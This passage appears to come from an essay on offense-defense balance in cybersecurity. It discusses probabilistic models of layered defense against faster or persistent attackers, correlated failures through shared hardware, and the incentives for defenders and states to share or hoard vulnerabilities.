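e^(−λτn)

Doubling the speed of both sides leaves λτ unchanged, although faster attackers can also try more often. If only the attacker gets faster, λτ falls and the risk rises steeply. With 20 layers, a drop in λτ from 1 to 0.5 makes each attack about 22,000 times as likely to succeed, and the defender would need 40 layers to bring that likelihood back to its original level.

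This result supports part of the parity argument, since a defender who relies on catching intruders has to keep up with them. But the defender can make up for slower detection with more layers of defense. Defenders can also slow attackers down, since an attacker can't get past a required waiting period by thinking faster. Lohn's examples include limiting how fast data can leave and requiring a person to approve risky actions.

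Attackers are more capable in Lohn's third model. Once they have beaten a layer, they can always beat it again, until defenders catch them and repair everything. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers gets through is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers reduces that chance to about two in 100 million.

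The assumption behind all these figures, that layers fail independently, may not hold against new attack classes. A browser may have a memory-safe language, a sandbox and a separate process for each site, but all three run on the same processor and memory chips. A flaw in that hardware could defeat all of them at once, and detection may fail too. If each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of using such a flaw, a million attacks have about a 63% chance of at least one success, however many layers the defender adds. (This extension of the figures is the author's own.)

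Layers of defense protect against a new class of attack only if they don't all rely on the assumption it violates. Requiring two machines from different manufacturers to approve a payment would protect better than using two sandboxes on one chip, though the machines might still share a type of memory or a signature scheme. Checking for shared components is a practical way to prepare for unknown attacks because a defender can do it without knowing the components' flaws.

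### Sharing what defenders find

Garfinkel and Dafoe define the "defender" in their software model as everyone with an interest in patching the system, and they assume that when one member of this group finds a flaw, all of them effectively have. Under this assumption, a small company can be safe even if it is far less capable than its attackers, as long as someone else in the group matches them and the fix arrives in time. Schneier similarly argues that attackers can spread the cost of one discovery over many attacks, and that defenders can spread theirs only if they share what they find.

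Governments may prefer not to share the vulnerabilities they find. *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* models two states that can either report vulnerabilities to the product's maker or keep them to attack each other. In both versions of the game, at least one state has an incentive to attack rather than protect its own systems, so mutual defence is not stable. The temptation should be greatest for a new attack class, which works against nearly every computer of a given type, including those of the state that keeps it secret.
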